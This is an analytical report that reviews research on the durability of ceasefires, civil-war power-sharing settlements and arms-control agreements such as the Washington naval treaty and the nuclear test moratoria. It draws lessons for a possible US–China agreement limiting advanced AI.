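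The kind of outside pressure makes a difference to how long peace lasts. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, collected every case of outside pressure in a sample of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Outsiders choose which wars to interfere in, so she also used matching, which compares ceasefires with pressure only to similar ceasefires without it, and the results held. Matching deals with this selection more directly than adding control variables does, but neither method can account for differences that no one has measured.

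One plausible reading is that belligerents expect military pressure to continue because sending troops takes more commitment than making statements. This matters for proposals that other governments push the United States and China into an AI agreement, because few outsiders could apply military pressure to either country. A deal signed mainly to satisfy world opinion would belong to the group with the worst record.

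Historians reach a related conclusion without regressions. Strachan (2026), in *How do wars end?*, argues that all wars end in negotiation, even those that finish with unconditional surrender, because the defeated side has to accept that more fighting will not give it what it wanted. Governments, armies and peoples may accept this at different times. After 1807 several rulers had made terms with Napoleon, but their subjects fought on under French occupation. Strachan therefore thinks outside mediators have less influence than the moral appeal of peace suggests. He cites the American attempt to broker peace in Ukraine in spring 2025, when the two sides could not agree whether a ceasefire or a settlement should come first.

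AI rivals have fought no battles that could bring their expectations closer together, but shared testing of both countries' models might help do so if each country believed the results.

### Governments imposed by the victor

*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) is the most direct challenge to Fortna. It extended her data to cover every spell of peace after a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. It found that peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government, and that the strength of the ceasefire agreement had almost no effect.

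The two studies cover different wars, which may explain part of their disagreement. Only three of Fortna's forty-eight cases ended with one side eliminated or its government replaced: North and South Vietnam, the Soviet Union and Hungary, and Tanzania and Uganda. The other study's longer period includes both world wars, a detailed treaty that failed, and several countries that stayed at peace under new governments. A single score for agreement strength could also hide the value of one useful term among several useless ones. Still, if the terms of an agreement had a large and reliable effect, it should have remained when more wars were added.

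Most hazard models assume that a factor has the same proportional effect in the twentieth year of peace as in the first. In *Nonproportional Hazards and Event History Analysis in International Relations* (2003), Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Dan Reiter and Christopher Zorn instead used models in which effects could change over time, and found that the protection from an imposed government weakened as the years passed. Lo and colleagues later found that this benefit faded when the victor installed a puppet but not when it installed a democracy.

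The 1919 Treaty of Versailles contained most of the devices that Fortna associates with lasting peace. It demilitarised the Rhineland, the German region bordering France and the Low Countries, and limited the German army to 100,000 men. It also banned Germany from having tanks, submarines or an air force, and required it to admit Allied inspectors. Britain and the United States separately promised to defend France against a German attack. But the US Senate rejected the treaty, the American guarantee to France lapsed, and the British one lapsed with it.

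The rest decayed over about the next fifteen years. The inspectors left in 1927, and the last occupation troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. Meanwhile, the German army was secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Adolf Hitler announced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland the following year, and neither France nor Britain used force to stop him. Germany was at war with both again in 1939, less than twenty-one years after the armistice.

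Strachan's point about acceptance applies to the Treaty of Versailles. Many Germans did not believe that their army had lost the war. Strachan notes that Hitler quoted with approval a passage from 1812 in which the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz wrote that a people must defend its liberty to the last drop of blood. The passage, he says, captured the German mood after 1918. The treaty limited what Germany could do without giving any powerful group of Germans a stake in upholding it.

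In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and abolished its government. The western powers then helped West Germans build a democracy, whose constitution took effect in 1949. They soon relaxed the terms they had imposed. West Germany joined NATO, the western military alliance, in 1955 and rebuilt an army inside it. In the 1990 treaty that restored its full sovereignty, Germany accepted a ceiling of 370,000 troops and confirmed that it would have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It has not fought any of the four occupying powers for more than eighty years. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* lists Germany, Japan and Italy as defeated enemies that became peaceful and prosperous democracies.

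East Germany, where the Soviet Union installed a communist government, is closer to the puppet pattern. That government collapsed in 1989 and 1990, once Moscow would no longer use force to protect it. No war followed, so the case is a better example of a puppet depending on its patron to stay in power than of a relapse into war.

The contrast between 1919 and 1945 suggests that imposing a new government on a defeated state helps peace last, but too much else changed after 1945 to be sure. West Germany and its former Western enemies had a common opponent in the Soviet Union, American troops stayed, and nuclear weapons would have made another great war far more destructive. Any of these might have kept the peace even if the Allies had not imposed a government.

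Occupation also works by overriding resistance. Japanese politicians objected to costly American demands during the occupation of 1945 to 1952, and the Americans forced them to comply, according to *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 military occupations between 1815 and 2003. Neither the United States nor China could do this to the other over AI without first winning a war or gaining a decisive technical lead. Two nuclear powers that want to avoid a fight therefore can't use the method that the statistics link most reliably to lasting peace. They would have to rely mostly on the terms of a settlement, whose effect on whether peace lasts is contested.

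### How few wars the estimates rest on

All these studies rely on a small number of historical cases. Fortna's model uses about a dozen variables to explain twenty-one resumptions of war. That is fewer than two resumptions per variable, while a common rule of thumb is ten. Nineteen of her forty-eight cases come from the Arab-Israeli conflict. She groups ceasefires from the same conflict when she calculates the uncertainty of her estimates, but this does not make up for the lack of data.

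Fortna's comparison between ceasefires with and without peacekeepers depends on very few events. War resumed in only three of the cases without peacekeepers. Had it resumed in two more, that group's raw failure rate would have been 36 percent instead of 21 percent. The adjusted effect of 85 to 90 percent is large enough that its sign is probably right, but its exact size is unreliable. When she added demilitarised zones and arms limits to the model, the estimated benefit of peacekeeping stayed the same but became less certain, sometimes losing statistical significance. Agreements with one strong term tend to have others, so the effect of each term is hard to isolate.

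The results also depend on how failure is defined. Fortna counts peace as having failed only when fighting meets a widely used dataset's definition of war, so the 1987 battles between Ethiopia and Somalia, which killed about 300 people, do not count. Israel and Syria count as a failure because they fought in Lebanon in 1982, although peace held on the Golan Heights, where the UN force separated them. Her data also end before India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful could change an estimate considerably.

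Werner identified shifts in relative strength after a war as the most important cause of renewed fighting, and Fortna's results are consistent with this. But a government that expects another war will build up its forces first, so the expectation of war may sometimes cause the shift. If the effect is real, an AI settlement would be harder to sustain, because the balance of power in AI can shift within months.

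### Lessons for a ceasefire in Ukraine

In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research for RAND, an American research organisation. They found no scholarly consensus that an agreement's content is the key to how long peace lasts. They still recommend most of Fortna's terms, along with precise and formal drafting, because a careful agreement is one of the few ways governments can show that they intend to keep their word.

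Their main warning comes from the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which never stopped the fighting in eastern Ukraine for long. The agreements did not clearly define the security zone or the withdrawal of heavy weapons, so each side could interpret them to its advantage. The monitors had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation. The agreements had no procedure for revising them when deadlines passed, and the parties only made a show of carrying them out. They also did little to address Russia's reasons for intervening, so Moscow had little incentive to comply. Strachan judges that they satisfied neither side and that Russia was only waiting.

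*What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that vague buffer zones and unarmed monitors do not stop hostilities, and proposes a force that could at least act as a tripwire. This seems to conflict with Fortna's estimate for unarmed monitors. But her estimate averages cases in which most governments acknowledged that they were parties to the ceasefire, whereas Russia presented itself as a mediator in a war it was helping to wage. Monitors who are not allowed to name violators can do little to referee a ceasefire, as was already clear in Kashmir.

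Traditional peacekeeping would also be hard to staff along the front line. At the ratio of past missions, about a hundred peacekeepers per kilometre, the line of more than 3,300 kilometres would need roughly 330,000. Charap and colleagues therefore want drones, cameras, balloons and satellites to do much of the monitoring. This equipment would give a neutral referee evidence that does not come from either side, though both armies already have their own and would learn little from it. Charap and colleagues would also treat interference with the sensors as a violation in its own right, a rule that an AI agreement could copy for devices that track chips or electricity use.

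To address shifting power, they also recommend scheduling reviews of the ceasefire and setting conditions, such as repeated violations, that would automatically start a renegotiation. Scheduled reviews let governments adjust the text before one of them decides to leave. They can also encourage a stronger party to demand more each time, so a treaty would have to say what stays in force if the talks fail.

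Security guarantees have the widest support among these analysts but the least statistical evidence. *In the Shadow of the Minsk Agreements* (Soldatenko, 2025) argues that Ukraine will need them to commit to a ceasefire. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recommends terms with political, economic and military consequences severe enough to deter Russia from violating them. Charap and colleagues think guarantees could help but note that there are very few historical examples. A guarantee also lasts only as long as the guarantor's interest in upholding it, as France discovered after 1919. For an AI agreement between the two strongest powers, it is hard to name a guarantor that could punish either.

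*How a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire could imperil Ukrainian and European security* (Smith, Lutsevych and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a ceasefire can create dangers of its own, which studies of how long peace lasts leave out. Those studies count a truce as a success for every month in which war does not resume, even if one side is using the time to prepare for war. An AI limit would likewise count as a success while both governments obeyed it, even if one of them was quietly stockpiling chips.

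### The predictors compared

| Feature | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive military victory | Longer peace | Fairly strong. Fortna finds decisive outcomes more stable than draws, and Werner and Yuen give a reason. |
| New government imposed by the victor | Longer peace, though the benefit fades with a puppet | Fairly strong in data from 1914 to 2001 (Lo and colleagues), but from few cases and of no use to rivals who have not fought. |
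| Monitors or peacekeepers | Longer peace | Moderate. The risk is 85 to 90 percent lower after adjustment, but only three ceasefires failed without them. |
| Demilitarised zones and joint commissions | Longer peace | Contested. Fortna finds a clear benefit; Lo and colleagues find almost none from agreement strength overall. |
| Guarantees by outside powers | Longer peace | Weak. Fortna finds a benefit, but there are very few examples. |
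| Precise and formal terms | Probably longer peace | Weak to moderate. The failure at Minsk supports the case for precision (Charap and colleagues). |
| Long history of disputes | Shorter peace | Moderate. |
| Shift in relative power after the ceasefire | Shorter peace | Moderate. Preparation for war may cause some of the shift. |
| Outside diplomatic pressure to stop fighting | Shorter peace | Moderate. Pechenkina's result holds when she compares similar ceasefires. |
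| Outside military pressure | Longer peace | Limited. It comes mainly from Pechenkina's study. |
| Time since the ceasefire | Falling risk, except near a deadline | Fairly strong as a pattern. Early failure of the weakest settlements may explain part of it. |
| Number of peacekeepers | No detectable effect | Weak. It comes from a single small dataset. |

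## What makes peace hold when former enemies share one government?

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Barbara Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that civil wars are harder to settle because the government and the rebels have to share one country afterwards, so they must disband or merge their forces and submit to a common authority. States that make peace with each other can keep their own armies.

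Civil wars are the closest precedent for an international monopoly on advanced AI, because its members, like former enemies who share a government, would depend on one joint body. Most ceasefires between states last because each army can retaliate. Members of a joint authority would give up part of that ability, as rebels do when they disarm.

### The vulnerable moment

Once one side's soldiers have disarmed and gone home, that side can neither survive a surprise attack nor punish the other for breaking its word. Walter thinks this period of weakness wrecks settlements even when both sides sincerely want peace and have agreed on land, elections and everything else. Each knows that the other may soon have a chance to win easily, so each treats small violations as the start of an attack and hesitates to keep disarming. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, adds the slower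 danger that when one side can no longer resist, its rival can take over the new government and set up a one-party state.

Disarming in small, matched steps may not secure peace after a civil war. Powell reports Fearon's result that concessions need not cause a war if each one shifts the odds only slightly, but Walter objects that in a civil war the steps have to end in full disarmament. At some point a side becomes too weak to defend itself, and a rival who means to cheat can keep every promise until then. A side that expects this will stop before that point or never start.

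She also claims that a disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe may still be unacceptable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a side values the settlement at 50 and continued war at 30. If an attack after disarming would leave it with 0, it should accept any risk of attack below 40 percent. If an attack would mean annihilation, which the side values at minus 1,000, even a 2 percent risk is too high. The vulnerable moment is most dangerous when the loser expects to be wiped out.

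The negotiators in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, worried about who would control the army. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe said in 1977 that he would rather the rebels have the army and the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than win a majority while Smith kept the army. Smith had made white control of the army and police during the transition a condition of any deal.

### What outside guarantees achieved

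Walter argues that peace holds when an outside power protects both sides until a new government and army can do so. She thinks the promise of protection is believable if the outside power has its own interest in keeping it, has enough force to punish either side, and shows its resolve, for example by stationing troops where an attacker would have to confront them.

She tested the idea on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The parties negotiated seriously in 17 of them, and eight of those wars ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Outsiders guaranteed six settlements, and all six lasted that long. Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, only two ended in a lasting settlement. That comparison overstates the support for the theory, because in 24 of the 35 the parties never held serious talks. The gap is still wide among the wars with serious talks, where all six with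 a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with two of the 11 without one.

Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970 were the two exceptions. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting, and in Yemen, the royalists relied on tribes hired for each operation. The leaders had no large partisan armies to disband, so they could make peace by buying the loyalty of generals or tribes. Walter argues that both cases support her theory because neither country had to pass through a vulnerable moment.

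The table follows the six guaranteed settlements past the five years that she required.

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Terms inside the country | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | A cabinet of two government and two opposition leaders | Civil war from 1975 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Moderate, from the United States | Extensive political and military power-sharing | No new civil war |
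| Sudan, 1972 | A personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie | Southern self-government with its own revenue; northerners and southerners in equal numbers in the southern command | Civil war from 1983 |
| Lebanon, 1976 | A largely Syrian force of 30,000 | Military matters only | Repeated fighting until 1990 |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | White settlers kept a fifth of the lower house and control of the air force | Mass killing of a former ally's supporters from 1983 |
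| Nicaragua, 1989 | 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers | Rebels policed their own zones; the outgoing government's party kept command of the army | No return to full civil war |

Large-scale violence returned in four of the six cases. Atlas and Licklider (1999), in *Conflict among Former Allies after Civil War Settlement*, studied some of these failures and found that wartime allies often turned on each other. In Zimbabwe and Lebanon, the violence between them again reached civil war. In Sudan it stayed low, but the government changed its policy, undermined the settlement and restarted the original war. A guarantee seems to help enemies get through disarmament but do less to protect them from later quarrels.

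Walter noticed that settlements with stronger outside guarantees, such as Lebanon's, tended to have less detailed internal terms than those with weaker guarantees, such as Sudan's. She concluded that peace can outlast the foreign troops only if there is a balance of power inside the country. But internal terms alone were not enough. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their areas, but without a guarantor the Ibos still feared a massacre and the talks failed.

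In *Committing to Peace* (2002), which extends her data to 1992, Walter separates reaching a deal from carrying it out. The parties signed a bargain in 62 percent of the civil wars where they held talks, but they never implemented almost half of those bargains. A third party's security guarantee and a promise of shared power best predicted success at both stages. Rwanda's 1993 agreement gave the rebels cabinet posts and a large share of a merged army, but the security guarantee was weak, since the UN sent only about 2,500 lightly equipped peacekeepers. Extremists on the government's side began the genocide of the Tutsi in April 1994. After they killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, the Security Council withdrew most of the force. The power-sharing terms may have made matters worse by threatening officials' positions.

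Guarantors may prefer wars that are ready to end, and so get credit for peace that was coming anyway. Walter checked whether guarantees went with other conditions that favour peace and found surprisingly few such links, but with so few guaranteed settlements, only a strong link would show up. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* raises another objection, that guarantees may not need force behind them. In El Salvador, for example, the government and the guerrillas made peace in 1992 under UN observers who could not have stopped an attack. Walter's category is also loose, since she counts both Haile Selassie's spoken promise and the 30,000 troops in Lebanon as guarantees.

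### Victory or negotiation

Harrison Wagner proposed in 1993 that peace might last longer if one side wins, because victory destroys the loser's organisation, while a power-sharing government leaves each faction able to restart the war. Roy Licklider's *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (1995) tested the claim on 91 civil wars. Settlements broke down more often than victories, but only in wars over identity, such as religion or ethnicity. In those wars, victories were also more likely than settlements to be followed by genocide, so counting only renewed war would treat some victories that led to genocide as successes.

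Monica Duffy Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, separated victories by who won them. Her data cover civil wars from 1940 onwards.

| How the war ended | Wars | Restarted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6 percent |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17 percent |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22 percent |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31 percent |

Monica Toft found that a victory lowered the chance of renewed war by 24 percentage points and a negotiated settlement raised it by 27, after allowing for the death toll, the intensity of the fighting, and whether the war concerned identity or territory. In an earlier paper, *Peace through Security*, she suggested that this is because negotiators offer former enemies benefits such as seats and aid, but rarely a credible threat of harm if they break the deal. Victorious governments can punish the losers but tend to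 offer them little. Victorious rebels, she argues, have both offered benefits and made credible threats. She advises building such threats into settlements rather than giving up on settlements.

The raw gap in failure rates between settlements and victories depends on very few wars. If two more of the 23 settlements had held, their failure rate would have been 13 percent, almost the same as the 12 percent for all victories. When Toft added national income to her model, the results for settlements and for rebel victories lost statistical significance, though she attributes this to missing data for more than half the cases. The timing of the wars favours her view that settlements fail more often, because most settlements date from the 1990s and so had fewer years in which to fail than victories from the 1940s or 1950s.

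The comparison is also complicated because settlements and victories come largely from different eras, with different superpowers supplying arms and aid. Howard and Stark, in *How Civil Wars End*, attribute the wave of settlements in the 1990s to a norm that arose when the United States dominated world politics, and they find that the norm changed after 2001.

Researchers also disagree about whether fewer people die when civil wars end in settlement or in victory. Toft found that the five wars that restarted after settlements (in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan) were about 50 percent deadlier, relative to population, than restarted wars in general. *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War* (Mason 2007) cites Caroline Hartzell's figures, in which wars that ended in victory killed an average of about 171,000 people in battle and wars that ended in settlement about 87,000. Neither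 comparison isolates the effect of how the war ended. Settled wars in Toft's data had lasted 173 months on average, compared with 66 for wars that ended in victory, and a long stalemate may drive people to negotiate.

The AI counterpart of a military victory would be one country winning the race outright and dictating terms. Based on Toft's figures, such an outcome could last, but Licklider's finding about genocide is a reason to judge it by more than how long it lasts.

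### How often civil wars come back

Toft's totals imply that 16 percent of civil wars restarted, but the share of countries that had repeated wars is much higher. Mason reports that in one dataset 28 of the 54 countries that had a civil war after 1945 had more than one, and two other datasets give 33 of 69 and 39 of 75. In a similar count for the World Bank's 2011 *World Development Report*, Walter later found that 57 percent of countries with a civil war between 1945 and 2009 went on to have another conflict.

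Much of the difference comes from what researchers count. Toft counts settled wars that restart, while the country totals also include new wars by different rebels over different issues. An AI authority would likewise have to survive both a quarrel among its founders and a challenge from a newcomer. Mason notes that several studies found the risk falling with each year of peace, whatever the country's economy or political system, which makes it less likely that the fall only reflects fragile settlements failing early.

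### Four ways to share power

A disarmed side also needs protection against losing everything in the first election. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998 and sorted the terms into four kinds of power-sharing:

- Political terms reserve cabinet posts or seats for each side, or elect parliament in proportion to votes.
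- Territorial terms give a region its own government.
- Military terms merge the armies or fix each side's share of the officers.
- Economic terms divide land, oil revenue or public spending.

They found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement included more of these four kinds. They reached the same conclusion in a later book on settlements up to 1999. Having several kinds works like insurance, because a party that loses an election may still control its home region, and a party cheated out of public money may still have officers in the army.

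Former enemies can promise to merge their armies more easily than they can do it. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) compared 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that included military terms, and found that peace had better prospects where the parties carried out those terms completely. Hoddie and Hartzell regard this as evidence that merging forces shows each side the other's good faith. Trust could also have come first, since parties that already trust each other find it easier to merge their armies. The 2019 article *Power Sharing* separates formal rules from whether rival groups actually hold office together, a distinction that studies of treaty texts can miss.

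Critics doubt that power-sharing institutions cause the peace. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, found that the way a war ended shaped whether a country adopted power-sharing, and that power-sharing did not prevent new conflict. But in the newest large study, Lars-Erik Cederman and his co-authors concluded in 2022 that including ethnic groups in the executive, or giving them regional power, both secures peace and prevents conflict, according to Fontana's *Institutional Designs to Manage Ethnic Diversity in Conflict Affected States*. Their results may look better partly because they counted actual inclusion in power.

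Even where power-sharing keeps the peace, it can preserve the wartime factions. Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, reserves its three-member presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, which excludes all other citizens. War has not returned, but politicians still win office mainly by appealing to their own group. Guaranteed posts also give leaders less reason to earn public support. Sriram and Zahar (2009), writing about Africa, warn that power-sharing can produce states that are less democratic and unresponsive to citizens' need for security.

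South Sudan is a difficult case for Hartzell and Hoddie. *South Sudan and the Four Dimensions of Power-Sharing* finds all four kinds of power-sharing in both the 2005 agreement between north and south Sudan and the 2015 agreement between South Sudan's own factions. The 2005 agreement held until the south voted for independence in 2011. The 2015 agreement collapsed within a year, when the president's and vice-president's troops fought each other in the capital, where both men had kept separate forces despite agreeing to share power.

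Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild proposed power dividing as an alternative to giving each faction a fixed share of one government. It spreads decisions among several bodies with different majorities and leaves some matters, such as religion, outside government. A faction that loses in one body can then win in another, and its members may find allies across the old front line. A Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper compares the two approaches and sets out criticisms of both. An obvious difficulty with power dividing is that people who have just stopped fighting must trust courts and legislatures that have no record yet.

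### Peacekeepers in civil wars

Fortna's 2008 book *Does Peacekeeping Work?* addresses the objection that peacekeepers look successful because they go to easy cases. She studied ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 1999, using the same two steps as in her study of wars between states, and again found that peacekeepers mostly went to harder cases, such as places where neither side had won. Holding those conditions constant, she found that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half, even on cautious assumptions.

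Her two steps answer the objection better than control variables alone would. For peacekeeping to have no real effect, the UN would have to choose cases that are harder by every sign researchers can measure but easier in ways they cannot measure. That is possible but would be an odd coincidence.

Fortna also interviewed government and rebel leaders in Mozambique, in Sierra Leone and in Bangladesh, where the government ended a regional rebellion without peacekeepers. She found that small missions with the consent of both sides often did as well as larger ones with a mandate to fight. Much of the peacekeepers' influence came from money, information and politics. In Mozambique, a UN trust fund helped the rebels become a political party, so their leaders had an income and a future without their army. Fortna's finding fits the Central American objection to Walter better than it fits Walter's emphasis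 on force.

### Outside states that want a different result

Outsiders can also break a peace. Scholars call anyone who tries to wreck a settlement a spoiler, and a foreign state that armed one side during the war has the contacts, and sometimes the motive, to become one. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* analyses agreements signed between 1985 and 2004. In 67 percent of the countries it covers, several foreign states had intervened. Peace lasted longer where the former backers' political and economic relations with the new government improved, and it broke sooner where one backer's relations improved and another's worsened.

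A foreign backer dissatisfied with the new order can promise its old ally weapons, and that promise is most valuable while the other side is disarming. Mozambique's first peace agreement, in 1992, had broad support from the powers that had intervened in the war, and it ended the fighting. Angola went through three failed agreements before peace came in 2002. UNITA, the rebel movement the United States had supported, returned to war after losing the 1992 election, which both had expected UNITA to win.

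Peace in Angola depended a good deal on victory, which weakens the contrast. Government troops had killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, about six weeks before the final agreement. The causation behind the statistical result could also run the other way, because foreign governments trade more with a country that already looks stable.

### Disarming and dividing control over AI

States that joined an AI authority would keep their armies and nuclear weapons, so they would be less exposed than disarmed rebels. How much less depends on whether those weapons could still restrain whoever controlled the authority's AI systems, which Delaney and his critics dispute. If the weapons could not, a state that closed its own AI programme would be exposed much as rebels are when they hand in their rifles.

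The civil war record suggests that members of a joint AI body should set up shared control and see it work before they give up their own programmes. Each would also want a fallback during the transition. In Zimbabwe, the rebels' assembly points lay near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, which gave them an escape route, and white settlers could keep British citizenship for the same purpose. A member's fallback might be a reserve of chips on its own soil, which it could use again if a rival took over the joint body. But the reserve would also help a member that wanted to break out of the agreement. Members would therefore still face Walter's threshold, because they must either keep enough to restart a race or eventually depend on the authority.

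Hartzell and Hoddie's findings favour giving each member several separate protections rather than only a vote. These could include a say over decisions, staff inside the project, custody of some of the hardware and a guaranteed share of the benefits. South Sudan's experience suggests that mixing staff matters more than adding titles, because leaders there shared government posts but did not merge their forces. Fixed shares also lock in the existing factions, which would be a severe problem in AI because the balance of strength can change within a year.

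A deal between the two leading powers could also provoke those it leaves out. Colombia's settlement of 1958 divided public posts equally between the Liberals and the Conservatives and alternated the presidency between them. It ended the war between the two parties but shut everyone else out of office, and within a decade left-wing guerrillas had begun an insurgency that lasted for more than fifty years. Land and poverty also drove the insurgency, but the closed system gave the guerrillas a grievance.

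Colombia also managed without an outside guarantor, as the strongest states would have to. In most of Walter's guaranteed settlements, the guarantor could intimidate the parties, as Britain could in Zimbabwe, Ethiopia in Sudan, Syria in Lebanon and the United States in the Dominican Republic. No country has that power over the United States and China. Fortna's small missions offer a partial substitute, because observers need access more than force. But the UN Security Council authorised most of those missions, and both countries have a veto there.

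## How have past agreements to hold back weapons and technologies ended?

Governments have often agreed in peacetime to limit what they build, test or sell. These agreements are more like verified restraint in AI than a ceasefire is, because the parties keep their own programmes and promise not to take them past a certain point. The table lists five well-known cases, with nuclear testing split into two periods.

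| Agreement | What it limited | Main checks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and press reports | 1922 to 1936 |
| First nuclear test moratorium | All nuclear tests | Each side's own instruments | 1958 to 1961 |
| Present test moratorium | Nuclear explosions | A worldwide sensor network | Since 1996 among the five major nuclear powers |
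| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | National reports and air samples | Since 1989 |
| START treaties | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, data exchange, satellites | 1994 to 2009 and 2011 to 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Uranium enrichment | International inspectors | From 2016; the United States left in 2018 |

### Why rivals seldom agree to limit arms

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Two rivals that both armed less could keep the same balance of power and save much of the money, so arms races pose the same puzzle that Fearon raised about war. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain them, because a government could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating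 can also reveal targets and weaknesses.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Cheating must not pay, which (leaving out the discounting of future gains) requires that

(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*.

Here *s* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given month, and *d* is the chance that the watcher catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for compliance, which stops once the watcher learns of the cheating. *G* is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, and *k* is the monthly cost of seeking them.

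Deterring faster breakouts requires much better monitoring. If *R* is 5, *G* is 30 and *k* is 0.1, a detection rate of about 3 percent a month is enough to deter a secret effort that has a 1 percent chance of succeeding each month. If the chance of success is 3 percent a month, the detection rate must be about 13 percent.

Inspections must also leave the inspected state safe from attack. Suppose the stake is worth 100, and a conflict now would leave the watcher with 55 and the inspected state with 40. In the faster case above, the deal survives if what the watcher learns from inspections raises its expected result from attacking to 59, but fails at 60. If the banned weapons are kept near other secrets, there may be no level of inspection that deters cheating without encouraging an attack.

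After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. These inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's security because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

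In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that their own country could not accept them. The final deal got around this problem partly by using a sensor at a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

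AI data centres have most of the features that make inspection hard. A forbidden training run uses the same chips as permitted work, and the building may also hold a company's most valuable algorithms. The equivalent of the missile sensor would be a device that reports how much computing took place without revealing the program.

In the model, some deal is always possible if inspections expose nothing useful to an attacker, even when one side could gain a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, the slower side would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. But this assumes that it keeps its ability to respond, and a government that let its AI engineers disperse during a long halt would not have kept it.

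Coe and Vaynman do better at explaining which deals governments sign than how long those deals last. The three settings they study (Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of all military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how often inspection was the main obstacle. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, starts with the prior question of whether the adversaries want to negotiate at all.

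### Warships that spies could count

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to stop building battleships for ten years, with some exceptions, and to cap their fleets. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No inspectors checked compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue that none were needed, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see them. One historian writes that the US government considered battleships "easy to count and difficult to hide".

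The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would find how few weapons it had in store. If France learned this, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

Governments cheated a little on tonnage, which spies could not measure precisely, but this mattered less than what the treaty allowed. It limited the size of cruisers (smaller, faster warships) but not their number, so navies built more of them until the London treaty of 1930 capped those too. The first treaty also let Japan and the United States convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

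The naval limits agreed between the world wars collapsed because Japan no longer wanted them. Many Japanese naval officers resented having a smaller quota than Britain and the United States. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, months after his government accepted the London limits, and he died the next year. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. The governments that followed deferred more to the armed forces, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Until then, the limits had reduced spending on large warships for over a decade, although spending on other arms continued.

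### Two halts to nuclear testing

On 31 October 1958 the United States began a one-year suspension of nuclear tests, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. Britain also suspended its tests, and the three governments began negotiations in Geneva on a permanent ban.

The talks stalled over how to detect underground explosions. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes Soviet resistance to a fear that spies would discover how much Moscow had exaggerated its arsenal. Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this case well because the inspections needed to prevent cheating would have exposed Soviet weakness.

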